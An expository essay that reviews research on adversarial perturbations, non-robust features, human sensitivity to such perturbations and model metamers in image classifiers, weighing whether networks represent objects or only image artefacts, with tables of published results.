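Non-robust features, the fragile patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, help to predict the labels of ordinary photographs, but they might do so for different reasons. A fine pattern that predicts the label "cat" may come from the cats, whose whiskers appear as thin bright lines. It may come from the camera, since fine fur can interfere with the grid of the sensor and produce coloured bands that aren't on the animal. Or it may come from how someone collected the pictures, if most of the cat pictures came from a website that compressed its files heavily.

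Of these, only the whiskers are a distal property. The bands carry information about the fur but exist only in the image, and the compression traces carry information about the website. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues can't show which of the three a network learned, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection, and a network that had learned any of these patterns would have labelled the test photographs correctly.

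### Artefacts that carry information

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues that non-robust features may be artefacts, a possibility between real pattern and random noise that researchers have overlooked. An artefact is a systematic by-product of the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. This misleads a naive listener, but weather forecasters use the same effect to measure speed.

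Another of Buckner's examples, from mathematics, shows that whether an artefact is a fault depends partly on the purpose. Adding up smooth waves can approximate an abrupt step in a signal, but the sum overshoots next to the step by about 9% of the step's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't remove it. The overshoot reliably marks where the step is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Buckner suggests that it could help someone who wants the timing of a heartbeat and seriously mislead someone who needs its voltage to set a pacemaker.

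Buckner claims only that, without a theory of where non-robust features come from, nobody can rule out that they are artefacts. The fact that people can't see them is poor evidence either way. Many animals have a fourth kind of colour receptor and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people cannot. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes the resulting worry for science, that a network might be an "actually smart Hans", succeeding through features that generalise well but for which people have no concept. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

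### Green, grue and non-robust features

Buckner uses Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" to explain why successful prediction alone can't settle what a network has learned. A thing is grue if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours after that date. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but so would the definition of "green" for someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date or green after it). Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices.

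The same problem arises for networks. A whisker detector would do just as well in training and on the usual test as a detector that matches it on every ImageNet photograph but not on other photographs. Nakkiran observes that every robust feature has a fragile counterpart that agrees with it on all the data, which is more or less the riddle of grue applied to images.

W. V. Quine answered Goodman by appealing to evolution, which shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Non-robust features are not natural in this sense, since people don't notice them. Buckner replies that this doesn't disqualify them. Quine himself expected mature sciences to drop everyday similarity in favour of whatever features led to the best-confirmed theories.

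Buckner proposes that researchers decide which features are fit for scientific use by sorting them into kinds and finding out which architectures and training settings produce each kind. A feature that mixes a reliable pattern with a useless fragile one is gerrymandered, like the predicate "grue", and a better feature can always replace it. He also recommends triangulation, which means studying the same question with several independent methods and trusting the answers that recur. Scientists can also weigh a feature's obscurity against its virtues, such as precision and insensitivity to background conditions. Insensitivity to background conditions comes closest to constancy, because a feature that predicts "cat" only in files from one camera lacks it.

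Crawford and colleagues took perturbed pictures and randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured them. Standard perturbations still produced the intended wrong label 95.1% of the time. Perturbations computed to fool a single network did so only 3.9% of the time, and the network usually returned to the correct label. This suggests that patterns shared by several networks are less likely to be quirks of one of them. But the networks all learned from the same photographs, so they could share a sensitivity to coloured bands or compression traces.

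### Features that help with only one task

Li and colleagues varied the training task instead. They note that an attacker can add a meaningless mark to some training pictures and give them all one label, which teaches a network to associate the mark with that label. The mark then helps the network classify pictures, though it has nothing to do with the objects in them. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help a network that learns in other ways.

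They made two versions of CIFAR-10, one intended to contain only robust features and the other only non-robust ones, and did the same for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 categories. They followed the method that Ilyas and colleagues had used for their robust set, but made the non-robust versions with an ordinary classifier and only small changes to each picture.

They then trained networks on each version in four ways. One task was to name the categories. The others used no labels: matching differently altered copies of a picture, filling in hidden parts, and removing added noise. After the training without labels, a linear classifier learned to name the categories from the network's internal activity. The score is

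relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the selected features / accuracy after training on ordinary pictures.

| Training task | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming categories | 88.0% | 91.4% | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Matching altered copies | 79.1% | 43.3% | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Filling in hidden parts | 89.6% | 30.7% | 69.1% | 13.4% |
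| Removing noise | 83.1% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 14.1% |

Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were about as useful as robust ones for classifying CIFAR-10 images but much less useful for the other tasks. They also found that perturbations transferred well between architectures trained on labels but poorly between tasks. They therefore argue that non-robust features are shortcuts rather than real features.

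Further results from Li and colleagues make the distinction between tasks look less sharp. In one test, a network trained by matching altered copies classified 78.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. If the network in the table was equally accurate, its 43.3% relative score means it classified about 34% of pictures correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Perturbations aimed at the matching task lowered classification accuracy only to 70.3%, but a simplified version of the same attack lowered it to 33.2%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction is not absolute.

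They also extracted non-robust features from the networks trained without labels. Features from the matching task gave 60.0% accuracy when a new network learned by matching, but only 18.7% when it learned from labels. Features from the filling-in task gave 22.2% when the new network learned by filling in and 21.7% when it learned by matching, so they were not very specific to one task, nor very useful for either.

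### Is usefulness across tasks the right test?

Usefulness across tasks is neither necessary nor sufficient for a property to belong to the scene. The weave of a cloth belongs to the scene and distinguishes linen from cotton, but it can be useless for most tasks. A network learning to fill in large hidden parts of a small picture, for example, could do well without it. Compression traces don't belong to the scene, but they run through a whole file, so they could help a network to fill in a hidden part or to recognise two crops of the same picture. If the cat pictures came from a different website than the dog pictures, the traces would also predict the label.

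Li and colleagues also define a feature's overall usefulness as its lowest score across the tasks. Adding a task can lower this number but never raise it, so with enough tasks even colour might not count as useful.

A more specific difficulty is that the patterns are faint. Elimadi describes non-robust features as low in amplitude, and here the limit on the change was 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squares, so the squared changes add up to at most 0.25. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If they typically differ from their average by a quarter of the full range, their squared differences add up to 3,072 × 0.0625, or 192. The perturbation is then at most about 0.13% of the variation in the picture. A network scored on how well it reconstructs pixels could ignore the perturbation with almost no effect on its score, whether it came from whiskers or from a website, but a network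 that has to name the categories in these pictures can't, because nothing else predicts the label.

The experiment shows that people should not assume a non-robust feature captures something basic about an object, since robust features easily passed the same test. The non-robust feature could still come from the scene.

### Parts of a dog's face

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise. A robust feature might respond to a whole dog, and a non-robust one to the texture of its nose. The nose predicts "dog" well but covers few pixels, so a small change can erase or imitate it. Springer et al. call such features entangled with robust ones, and contrast them with features that respond to unrelated accidents of the data set.

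To test whether robust and non-robust features are entangled, they trained classifiers on perturbed pictures with new labels, as in the relabelling experiment, so that only non-robust features should predict the labels. They then tested these classifiers on pictures made with an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature respond to unrelated patterns, the classifiers should do no better than guessing.

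| New labels in training | CIFAR-10, ordinary test | CIFAR-10, robust features only | ImageNet-9, ordinary test | ImageNet-9, robust features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8% | 21–23% | 49.2% | 24–31% |
| Fixed for each category | 21.9% | 11–14% | 38.3% | 22–24% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The ranges cover test sets made with four strengths of adversarial training. The fixed labels are the stricter test, because a network that relies on visible content should then score below chance. Accuracy was still about twice chance on nine groups of ImageNet categories, but only slightly above chance on CIFAR-10.

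This is reasonable evidence for some entanglement, but the test pictures probably kept some non-robust features, as the robust set of Ilyas and colleagues did. The classifiers may therefore have succeeded by using leftover non-robust features unrelated to anything a person would recognise. The dog's nose is only an illustration, because the experiment measured overlap between two sets of features and did not identify which part of an animal any of them responded to.

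Confirming that a network has a nose detector would not fully settle whether it represents scenes or only images. A real nose produces the dark, pebbled patch in the image, but the network might respond to that patch only at the size and sharpness usual in its training pictures.

### Separating object, camera and collection

A better test would change one possible source at a time. The three patterns from the cat example should then behave differently:

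| Change | Whiskers | Coloured bands from the sensor | Compression traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| New object, same camera and file settings | Change | Change | Stay |
| Same object, new camera and file settings | Stay | Change | Change |
| New collection, similar cameras | Still predict "cat" | Still predict "cat" | Stop predicting "cat" |

For *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, each of 47 image encoders had to find the matching one among pictures of other things. Every encoder did worse when those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the first photograph, and one fell from almost perfect to below 85%. The object still usually affected the choice more than the camera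 did, but the camera changed some answers.

File processing also left traces in the encoders' internal activity. A linear classifier applied to the activity of some vision-language encoders could identify which of six compression levels a picture had undergone with more than 80% accuracy. Encoders trained without labels generally retained less of this information, probably because their training altered the pictures more heavily. Ramos and colleagues confirmed that adding such alterations to the training of a vision-language model reduced the traces. However, they measured each encoder's whole response, and two cameras can differ in obvious ways such as colour and sharpness. Their results show that networks respond to how a picture was made, but do not establish that non-robust features in particular depend on this.

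Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, isolated non-robust features before testing how well they survive changes to the image. They repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of medical images. On tissue images in nine categories, a network trained only on non-robust features averaged 59.2% accuracy across the categories, compared with 11% for guessing. When they added blur, noise, compression and contrast changes to the test images, the accuracy of networks trained this way fell to only slightly above chance in four of the five collections. On the altered tissue images, a normally trained network scored 24.9% and an adversarially trained one 45.8%.

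That is weak evidence that most of these patterns depend on how the image was made, because blur and noise also destroy fine detail that belongs to the tissue. Enough blur would also hide a cat's whiskers in a photograph. A fair test needs a second camera that records the detail equally well. The random labels are another weakness, because robust features can leak into a training set labelled this way.

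Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, collected 2,140 ImageNet photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified and an adversarially trained one classified correctly. Filtering out the fine detail corrected 31.8% of the ordinary network's errors. But when they combined the fine detail of one of these photographs with the coarse content of another picture, the ordinary network repeated its original wrong answer only 0.17% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories.

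These errors don't seem to come from traces that push the network towards one label in any picture, because such traces should have carried the label with them to other pictures. But the result can't distinguish parts of objects from by-products of the camera, since whiskers pasted over a lorry probably wouldn't produce the answer "cat" either. Many of the photographs may also have been borderline cases, since cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of them from the group and added roughly as many others.

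None of these studies tested isolated non-robust features on an independently collected set of photographs, a gap that Mouton and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. One could fill it by training a network on fixed-target pictures and testing it on ordinary photographs from a new collection. If it still classified the objects better than chance, the patterns it had learned would not be accidents of the first collection. One could then photograph the same objects with two equally sharp cameras of different design. Patterns that come from the objects should lead to the same classifications in both sets of photographs, while the coloured bands, and the classifications that depend on them, should change with the sensor.

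## How people respond to the same perturbations

An adversarial perturbation changes a photograph but not the dog in it. If such perturbations change people's answers as well as a network's, then sensitivity to them can't by itself show that a system represents only images. The same reasoning would apply to people, and human vision is the standard example of a system that represents objects.

People's answers can also change without any misperception. If someone has to label a picture of an aeroplane either "dog" or "cat", a faint pattern may affect which label they choose. Experiments on people therefore have to distinguish a slight influence on choices from a mistake about what the picture shows.

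### A picture shown for 63 milliseconds

Computing a perturbation requires knowing how each pixel affects the observer's answer, and nobody knows this for a person. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied instead on the fact that perturbations computed for some networks often fool others. They computed perturbations for ten convolutional networks at once, after giving the networks a first layer that blurred the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does.

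Thirty-eight people chose between two categories, such as dog and cat or spider and snake. They saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of high-contrast noise. The perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps. People could notice the change, but with time to look they could still recognise the object. As a control, the researchers added the perturbation upside down, which kept its strength but broke its alignment with the picture. On two networks held back for testing, the upright perturbations worked 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down versions changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

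Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the perturbation was the right way up than in the control.

Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether the perturbation worked only by hiding something useful, such as an ear. They showed people pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" or "cat" by up to 40 steps. People chose the favoured category more than half the time, so damage to the picture can't explain the whole effect. But they had to choose one of the two, so the result doesn't show that anyone saw a dog.

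Elsayed and colleagues said that people with unlimited time are not fooled, and suggested that feedback within the brain might protect them. A later test makes this less certain. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, and the error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control. That difference is about as large as the lower estimates of the effect in brief viewing. Veerabadran and colleagues think the perturbation may have obscured parts of the animals, which could also explain some of the original effect.

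### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight online experiments with 1,800 participants to test whether people can see what a network is responding to. Most participants had to guess what label a machine had given each picture. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns or coloured static that a network had confidently classified as objects, and few were faintly altered photographs. Others were altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with a changed surface.

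When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's label for 74% of the abstract patterns. When they chose among 48 labels, 88% of participants picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict. The result was similar when the researchers simply asked, "What is this?"

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the 88% counts people, not answers. Guessing would produce one match in 48 pictures on average, so two matches were enough for a participant to count as agreeing. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those with exactly one match. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of matching answers:

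| Pictures | Options | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, all labels | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with a changed surface | 2 | 60% | 50% |

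In one of their new experiments, people chose among four labels for ten of the abstract patterns. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when each wrong label shared a visible feature with the pattern, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the other options for an orange curve that the network had called a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement also depended on the choice of pictures. It was below chance for some patterns that the network classified just as confidently, and at chance for new static images made to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18.

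Dujmović and colleagues make a good case that people mostly ruled out implausible labels, but they picked the competing labels to suit the pictures, so 28.5% is probably as much a low estimate as 49.8% is a high one. Zhou and Firestone also don't claim that people saw bagels and volcanoes. They distinguish looking like a thing from looking to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. An ordinary classifier can't express this difference, because it has to give every picture a label. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could guess the machine's answer from a faint perturbation spread over a whole photograph, so their results provide little evidence about perturbations of that kind.

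### Two copies of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested faint perturbations directly, with no time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. The largest change to any pixel value was 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments:

- In the first, one copy of a cat photograph had a perturbation that made networks more confident it was a cat, and the other had one that made them less confident.
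- In the second, a photograph of something else had a perturbation towards "cat" in one copy and the mirror image of that perturbation in the other.
- In the third, the two copies had perturbations towards different categories, so people might have to say which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

People were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the copy that the networks favoured. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, they chose it 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. With changes of at most 2 steps, people in the third experiment followed the perturbation 52% of the time. A network not used to compute the perturbations followed them 85.3% of the time.

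Each design has a weakness. In the first experiment, the perturbation could have made the cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. In the second, one copy was more visibly distorted, although a control suggested that people didn't choose on that basis. The third avoids both problems, since people's choices between the same two copies depended on which category the researchers asked about, but the question is strange. Together, the experiments make a trivial explanation unlikely. They still show only that people are sensitive to the perturbations, not that they misperceive the pictures, because people made few errors when naming a single perturbed picture, even at 16 steps.

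Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations computed for vision transformers with those computed for convolutional networks. People more often judged the pictures perturbed for transformers to be closer to the target category. Those perturbations also contained more edges, and the difference in edges weakly predicted people's choices (a correlation of 0.16). People may therefore have been responding to slightly altered contours, which are ordinary evidence about objects. A visual system that works out the scene from the image should be influenced a little by such evidence.

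### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects on people when the perturbations came from adversarially trained networks. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds, and had them choose among nine kinds of animal.

They measured a perturbation's size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, which ran from 0 to 1. Each picture had 150,528 values, so a perturbation of size 30, spread evenly, changes each value by 30/√150,528, or 0.077, which is about 20 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

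At this size, perturbations made using a ResNet-50 trained to withstand perturbations of size 3 stopped people from naming the original animal about 90% of the time. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had little effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on a very brief glimpse.

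Whether 30 counts as small depends on the comparison. Two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130, and random noise of size 30 hardly affects recognition. Blending in part of a photograph of the target animal, up to the same size, didn't lead people to choose that animal. But Gaziv and colleagues note on their demonstration page that studies of attacks on networks typically use sizes of 3 or less, or about 2 steps per value.

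The perturbation may therefore have added a new animal to the picture, in which case people who named that animal correctly described the altered picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found evidence that this can happen in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They collected 2,629 CIFAR-10 photographs that fooled their best adversarially trained network after changes of up to 8 steps. Three people named only about 64% of the altered pictures correctly, roughly 25 percentage points less than for the originals. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged that 727 of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The count is rough because all three people belonged to the research team.

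Forced choice is a problem here too. When Gaziv and colleagues started from pure noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target animal 70% of the time, although the pictures for some animals were often unconvincing. People may have been choosing the closest match. Letting them answer "none of these" or describe the picture freely would help to show what they saw.

### How large a change it takes

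More recent measurements show how much adversarial training has reduced the gap in sensitivity. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four of the more robust ImageNet networks. The table compares these with results for people and other networks, including Crawford and colleagues' figures for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

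| Observer | Source of the perturbation | Change per value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | The same network | Up to 3 steps | Accuracy falls from 94% to 4% |
| Four adversarially trained networks, ImageNet | The same network | Up to 4 steps | Accuracy falls from 71–80% to 42–62% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, CIFAR-10 | The same network | Up to 8 steps | Accuracy falls from 94% to 74% |
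| People, unlimited time | Ordinary networks | Up to 2 steps | 52% of forced choices follow it |
| People, 63–71 milliseconds | Ordinary networks | Up to 32 steps | Errors rise by 4 to 9 points |
| People, 200 milliseconds | Adversarially trained network | About 20 steps on average | About 90% of answers no longer name the original |

The rows come from different tasks and pictures, so they show only rough magnitudes. The comparison also favours people, because the researchers could compute perturbations for the networks but not for any person. Gaziv and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing the perturbations on a second adversarially trained network, which they had trained separately in the same way. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted this network. The gap between people and ordinary networks remained very large.

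Some of people's resistance to these perturbations may have little to do with recognising objects. Zhou and Firestone note that the eye may not resolve a faint perturbation, and that some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues reply that acuity can't be the main explanation, because many attacks rely on features that people can see but ignore. This argument applies better to visible patterns than to changes of 2 steps. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people were poor at detecting small perturbations but much better with changes of 8 steps.

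People and networks that are similarly sensitive to perturbations may still classify pictures differently. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of adversarially trained networks classified differently. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers. Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of other people matched those choices at least 85% of the time.

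The networks' figures had to average 50%, because exactly one of the two networks matches any given choice. But a network with human-like categories would have done clearly better than the others, and none of the four did. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that withstood perturbations better did not agree with people significantly more often.

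### What the difference in degree supports

A change of 2 or 3 steps can reverse an ordinary network's answer, but a change of 2 steps moves people's forced choices by only about 2 percentage points. This is good evidence that ordinary networks rely on patterns that people barely use. These results don't show whether those patterns come from the objects or the camera.

Resistance to adversarial perturbations is also different from perceptual constancy, because a change of lighting, distance or viewpoint would not normally produce such a perturbation. It is closer to filtering out noise, which Burge doesn't count as constancy. An adversarially trained network might therefore ignore changes of 4 steps and still fail to recognise an upturned chair. The difference in degree between people and networks supports a claim about which evidence they use, and how heavily they weigh it, more than a claim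 about whether networks represent objects at all.

The objects with altered surfaces in Zhou and Firestone's study come closer to testing constancy. An attacker changes the surface of a three-dimensional model, such as an orange, so that a network classifies it as a power drill from several angles and distances. The image changes with each view, but the surface pattern and the wrong label stay the same. The network may be responding to a real surface pattern that people disregard. But the attacker designed the pattern to work across many views, so it may instead produce a different misleading image in each one.

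## Images that a network treats as the same and people do not

An image can be changed until nobody recognises it while the activity inside a network stays almost the same. For example, an image that looks like static to people can produce nearly the same activity as a photograph of a bear. This is the converse of an adversarial perturbation, which barely changes the image but changes the network's answer.

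These images test whether a network tolerates only the right changes, a part of perceptual constancy that most of the other experiments leave out. A system with shape constancy responds to a coin as round from many angles, but it must also respond differently to things that aren't round. A broken scale that always shows 70 kilograms doesn't have constancy of weight, even though its reading stays the same whatever stands on it.

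### From noise to a match

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call these images model metamers. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activity in a chosen network layer as a natural image does. The name comes from colour research, where two lights are metamers if they contain different wavelengths but look identical.

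Any layer that discards information has metamers. Suppose a layer only adds up the brightness of two neighbouring pixels. Values of 0.2 and 0.8 give the same result as 0.5 and 0.5, and no later layer can recover the difference. Metamers are therefore a fault only if the network discards differences that people take into account.

To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues first recorded the activity *A* of every unit in the chosen layer when the network received a photograph. They then gave the network random noise, which produced some other activity *A*′, and adjusted the noise pixel by pixel to reduce

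‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖,

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared values. If a layer had two units with activity (3, 4) for the photograph and (3, 3.5) for the artificial image, this would be 0.5/5, or 0.1. The program took 24,000 steps for each image and left the network's connections unchanged throughout.

The match is never exact, so the researchers kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. The network's activity for the metamer had to match its activity for the photograph much better than it does for random pairs of training images. They compared the match with those of a million random pairs, using two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio. The network also had to put the metamer in the same category as the photograph. The correlations between metamer and photograph were typically close to 1.

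In the networks tested, two images that match in one layer also match in every later layer, but not necessarily in earlier ones. A metamer for a late layer can therefore differ from the photograph in everything that affects the earlier layers but not the late one.

### What people recognised

Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs from 16 everyday categories. People saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. About 20 people took part in each experiment, and each person saw only one version of any photograph.

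The task was fairly lenient, because people only had to name the metamer's category. Feather and colleagues thought that requiring the metamer to be indistinguishable from the photograph would be too strict for networks trained on a single task, because such training doesn't require a network to preserve everything a person can see.

The researchers tested five networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on larger collections, including CLIP. People recognised the early-layer metamers, which looked much like the originals. They were less accurate on metamers from later layers and close to chance, about 6%, on those from the last layers, although each network still recognised its own metamers as well as it recognised the photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them showed no reliable pattern. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave a similar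 result, and their late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

### What training changes

Networks trained without category labels show the same problem, so the labels aren't the cause. Feather and colleagues tested four networks trained to respond similarly to differently altered copies of the same photograph. People's recognition of metamers from these networks' late layers also fell to near chance, even though this training explicitly rewards a network for ignoring irrelevant changes.

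Texture bias isn't the cause either. Training ResNet-50 and AlexNet on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of repainted photographs that raises shape bias, didn't make their metamers any more recognisable to people. A network can evidently go by a cat's outline rather than its texture when the two conflict, and still respond to static as it does to a cat.

Adversarial training made metamers much more recognisable. All five adversarially trained networks in the main comparison improved on ordinary networks, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not help. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) measured the difference with two simpler tasks. In one, people saw an image made to match the network activity produced by a photograph, and chose whether it looked more like the photograph or the noise from which the search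 had started. In the other, they matched the image to one of three photographs, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

| Network | Chose the photograph over the noise: ordinary training | Adversarial training | Matched the right photograph: ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0% | 93% | 33% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 99.5% | 38% | 99.5% |
| VGG16 | 0% | 95.5% | 34% | 92% |

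An image can look quite distorted and pass the first task, because it only has to resemble the photograph more than it resembles noise. In the harder 16-category task, people still recognised the late-layer metamers of adversarially trained networks less well than natural photographs.

In *Study* (2023), the McGovern Institute's announcement of the results, Feather says the researchers don't really know why adversarial training helps. Resistance to perturbations doesn't seem to explain it, because among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted perturbations better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

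Two modified versions of AlexNet also resisted perturbations equally well but differed in how recognisable their metamers were. One smooths its internal activity before shrinking it from layer to layer, which stops fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The other begins with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise to their output during training. The first had much more recognisable metamers, but the improvement was mainly in the middle layers, and the last layers changed little.

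Networks that cope better with distorted photographs, sketches and silhouettes did not have more recognisable metamers. The correlation between the two was about −0.17 across 26 networks, some of them trained on very large collections. Larger training sets have improved performance on altered images, but they don't seem to have reduced this failure.

### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the other vision networks in the comparison. If networks trained on similar photographs learned to ignore the same things, the others should recognise these metamers. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, but they did better on metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across layers and networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised.

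The researchers conclude that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. Adversarial perturbations, by contrast, often fool several networks because those networks rely on similar patterns. Both findings can be true, since networks may respond to many of the same patterns in photographs but differ in which other images would produce the same response.

People might have idiosyncratic invariances too. Nobody can check by making metamers for a particular person, because the method needs access to the system's activity and connections. If every recognition system had such invariances, metamers would reveal no special difference between networks and people. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and architecture substantially reduced these invariances in networks, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them. This doesn't establish whether people have them.

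There is also a reason to expect people to treat fewer different images as the same. Feather and colleagues suggest that biological vision may represent an object's identity separately from its pose, rather than discarding irrelevant differences. Someone looking at an upturned chair sees that it is a chair and also that it is upside down. On this view, constancy doesn't require a stage at which all views of the chair produce the same activity, but training a network only to name the chair doesn't require it to keep other information, such as the chair's pose.

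Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to remove the quirks by matching several networks at once. Their program adjusted an image for ten steps to match one network, then ten steps to match the next, for 40,000 steps in all. They used layers at about 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

Metamers matched to four convolutional networks and three adversarially trained ones stayed recognisable even at the latest of these layers, but those matched to four vision transformers did not. Metamers matched to four adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often failed to recognise them. Lukas and colleagues report an average accuracy of 42% for late-layer metamers, compared with less than 20% in most previous experiments. These scores come from about 25 other networks, not from people.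 They also don't fully reflect how clear the images are, because accuracy was only 48% even on early-layer metamers, which usually look much like the original.

The result fits the idea that networks have different quirks, but it doesn't make any one of the networks more human-like. If a second network subtracts one pixel from the other, while the layer in the earlier example adds them, each has endless metamers for the values 0.2 and 0.8, but only the original pair gives the same outputs in both. Matching more networks leaves less room for the image to differ from the photograph, whatever each network ignores. This isn't the whole explanation, since matching four transformers was not enough.

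### Searching among natural-looking images

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for image changes that a network tolerates. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, varies the input to an image generator instead of raw pixels. The generator, trained on natural pictures, turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. The method searches for images that keep the activity of one output unit, such as the one for "cup", close to its original level while changing the activity in an earlier layer as much as possible. It tries many lists, keeps the better ones and varies them. Because it needs only the network's responses, not its connections, researchers could in principle use it on living neurons.

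A late-layer metamer has nearly the same late-layer activity as the photograph, whereas a late-layer image from Stretch-and-Squeeze has very different activity in that layer, and only the output unit's activity stays roughly constant. Stretch-and-Squeeze also has a looser standard of sameness, since the output unit's activity fell by 34% on average in one test on an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

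The kind of change depended on the layer. Pushing the image away in pixel values mainly altered its brightness and contrast. Pushing it away in a middle layer altered texture and colour, and doing so in a late layer altered viewpoint or the number of objects. These descriptions are the researchers' own, but a classifier could also tell the three groups of images apart. Tolerance of lighting and viewpoint is much closer to constancy than tolerance of static is.

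Twenty-five people then sorted such images into 12 categories after seeing each for 50 milliseconds. They recognised the images from the adversarially trained network better overall, but less well when the program had changed a later layer. For the ordinary network, late-layer images were the most recognisable. Other adversarially trained networks, whose accuracy followed people's closely, sorted both these images and metamers of the same photographs:

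| Layer matched or pushed away | Metamers, ordinary ResNet-50 | Metamers, adversarially trained | Stretch-and-Squeeze, ordinary ResNet-50 | Stretch-and-Squeeze, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99% | 99% | 22% | 94% |
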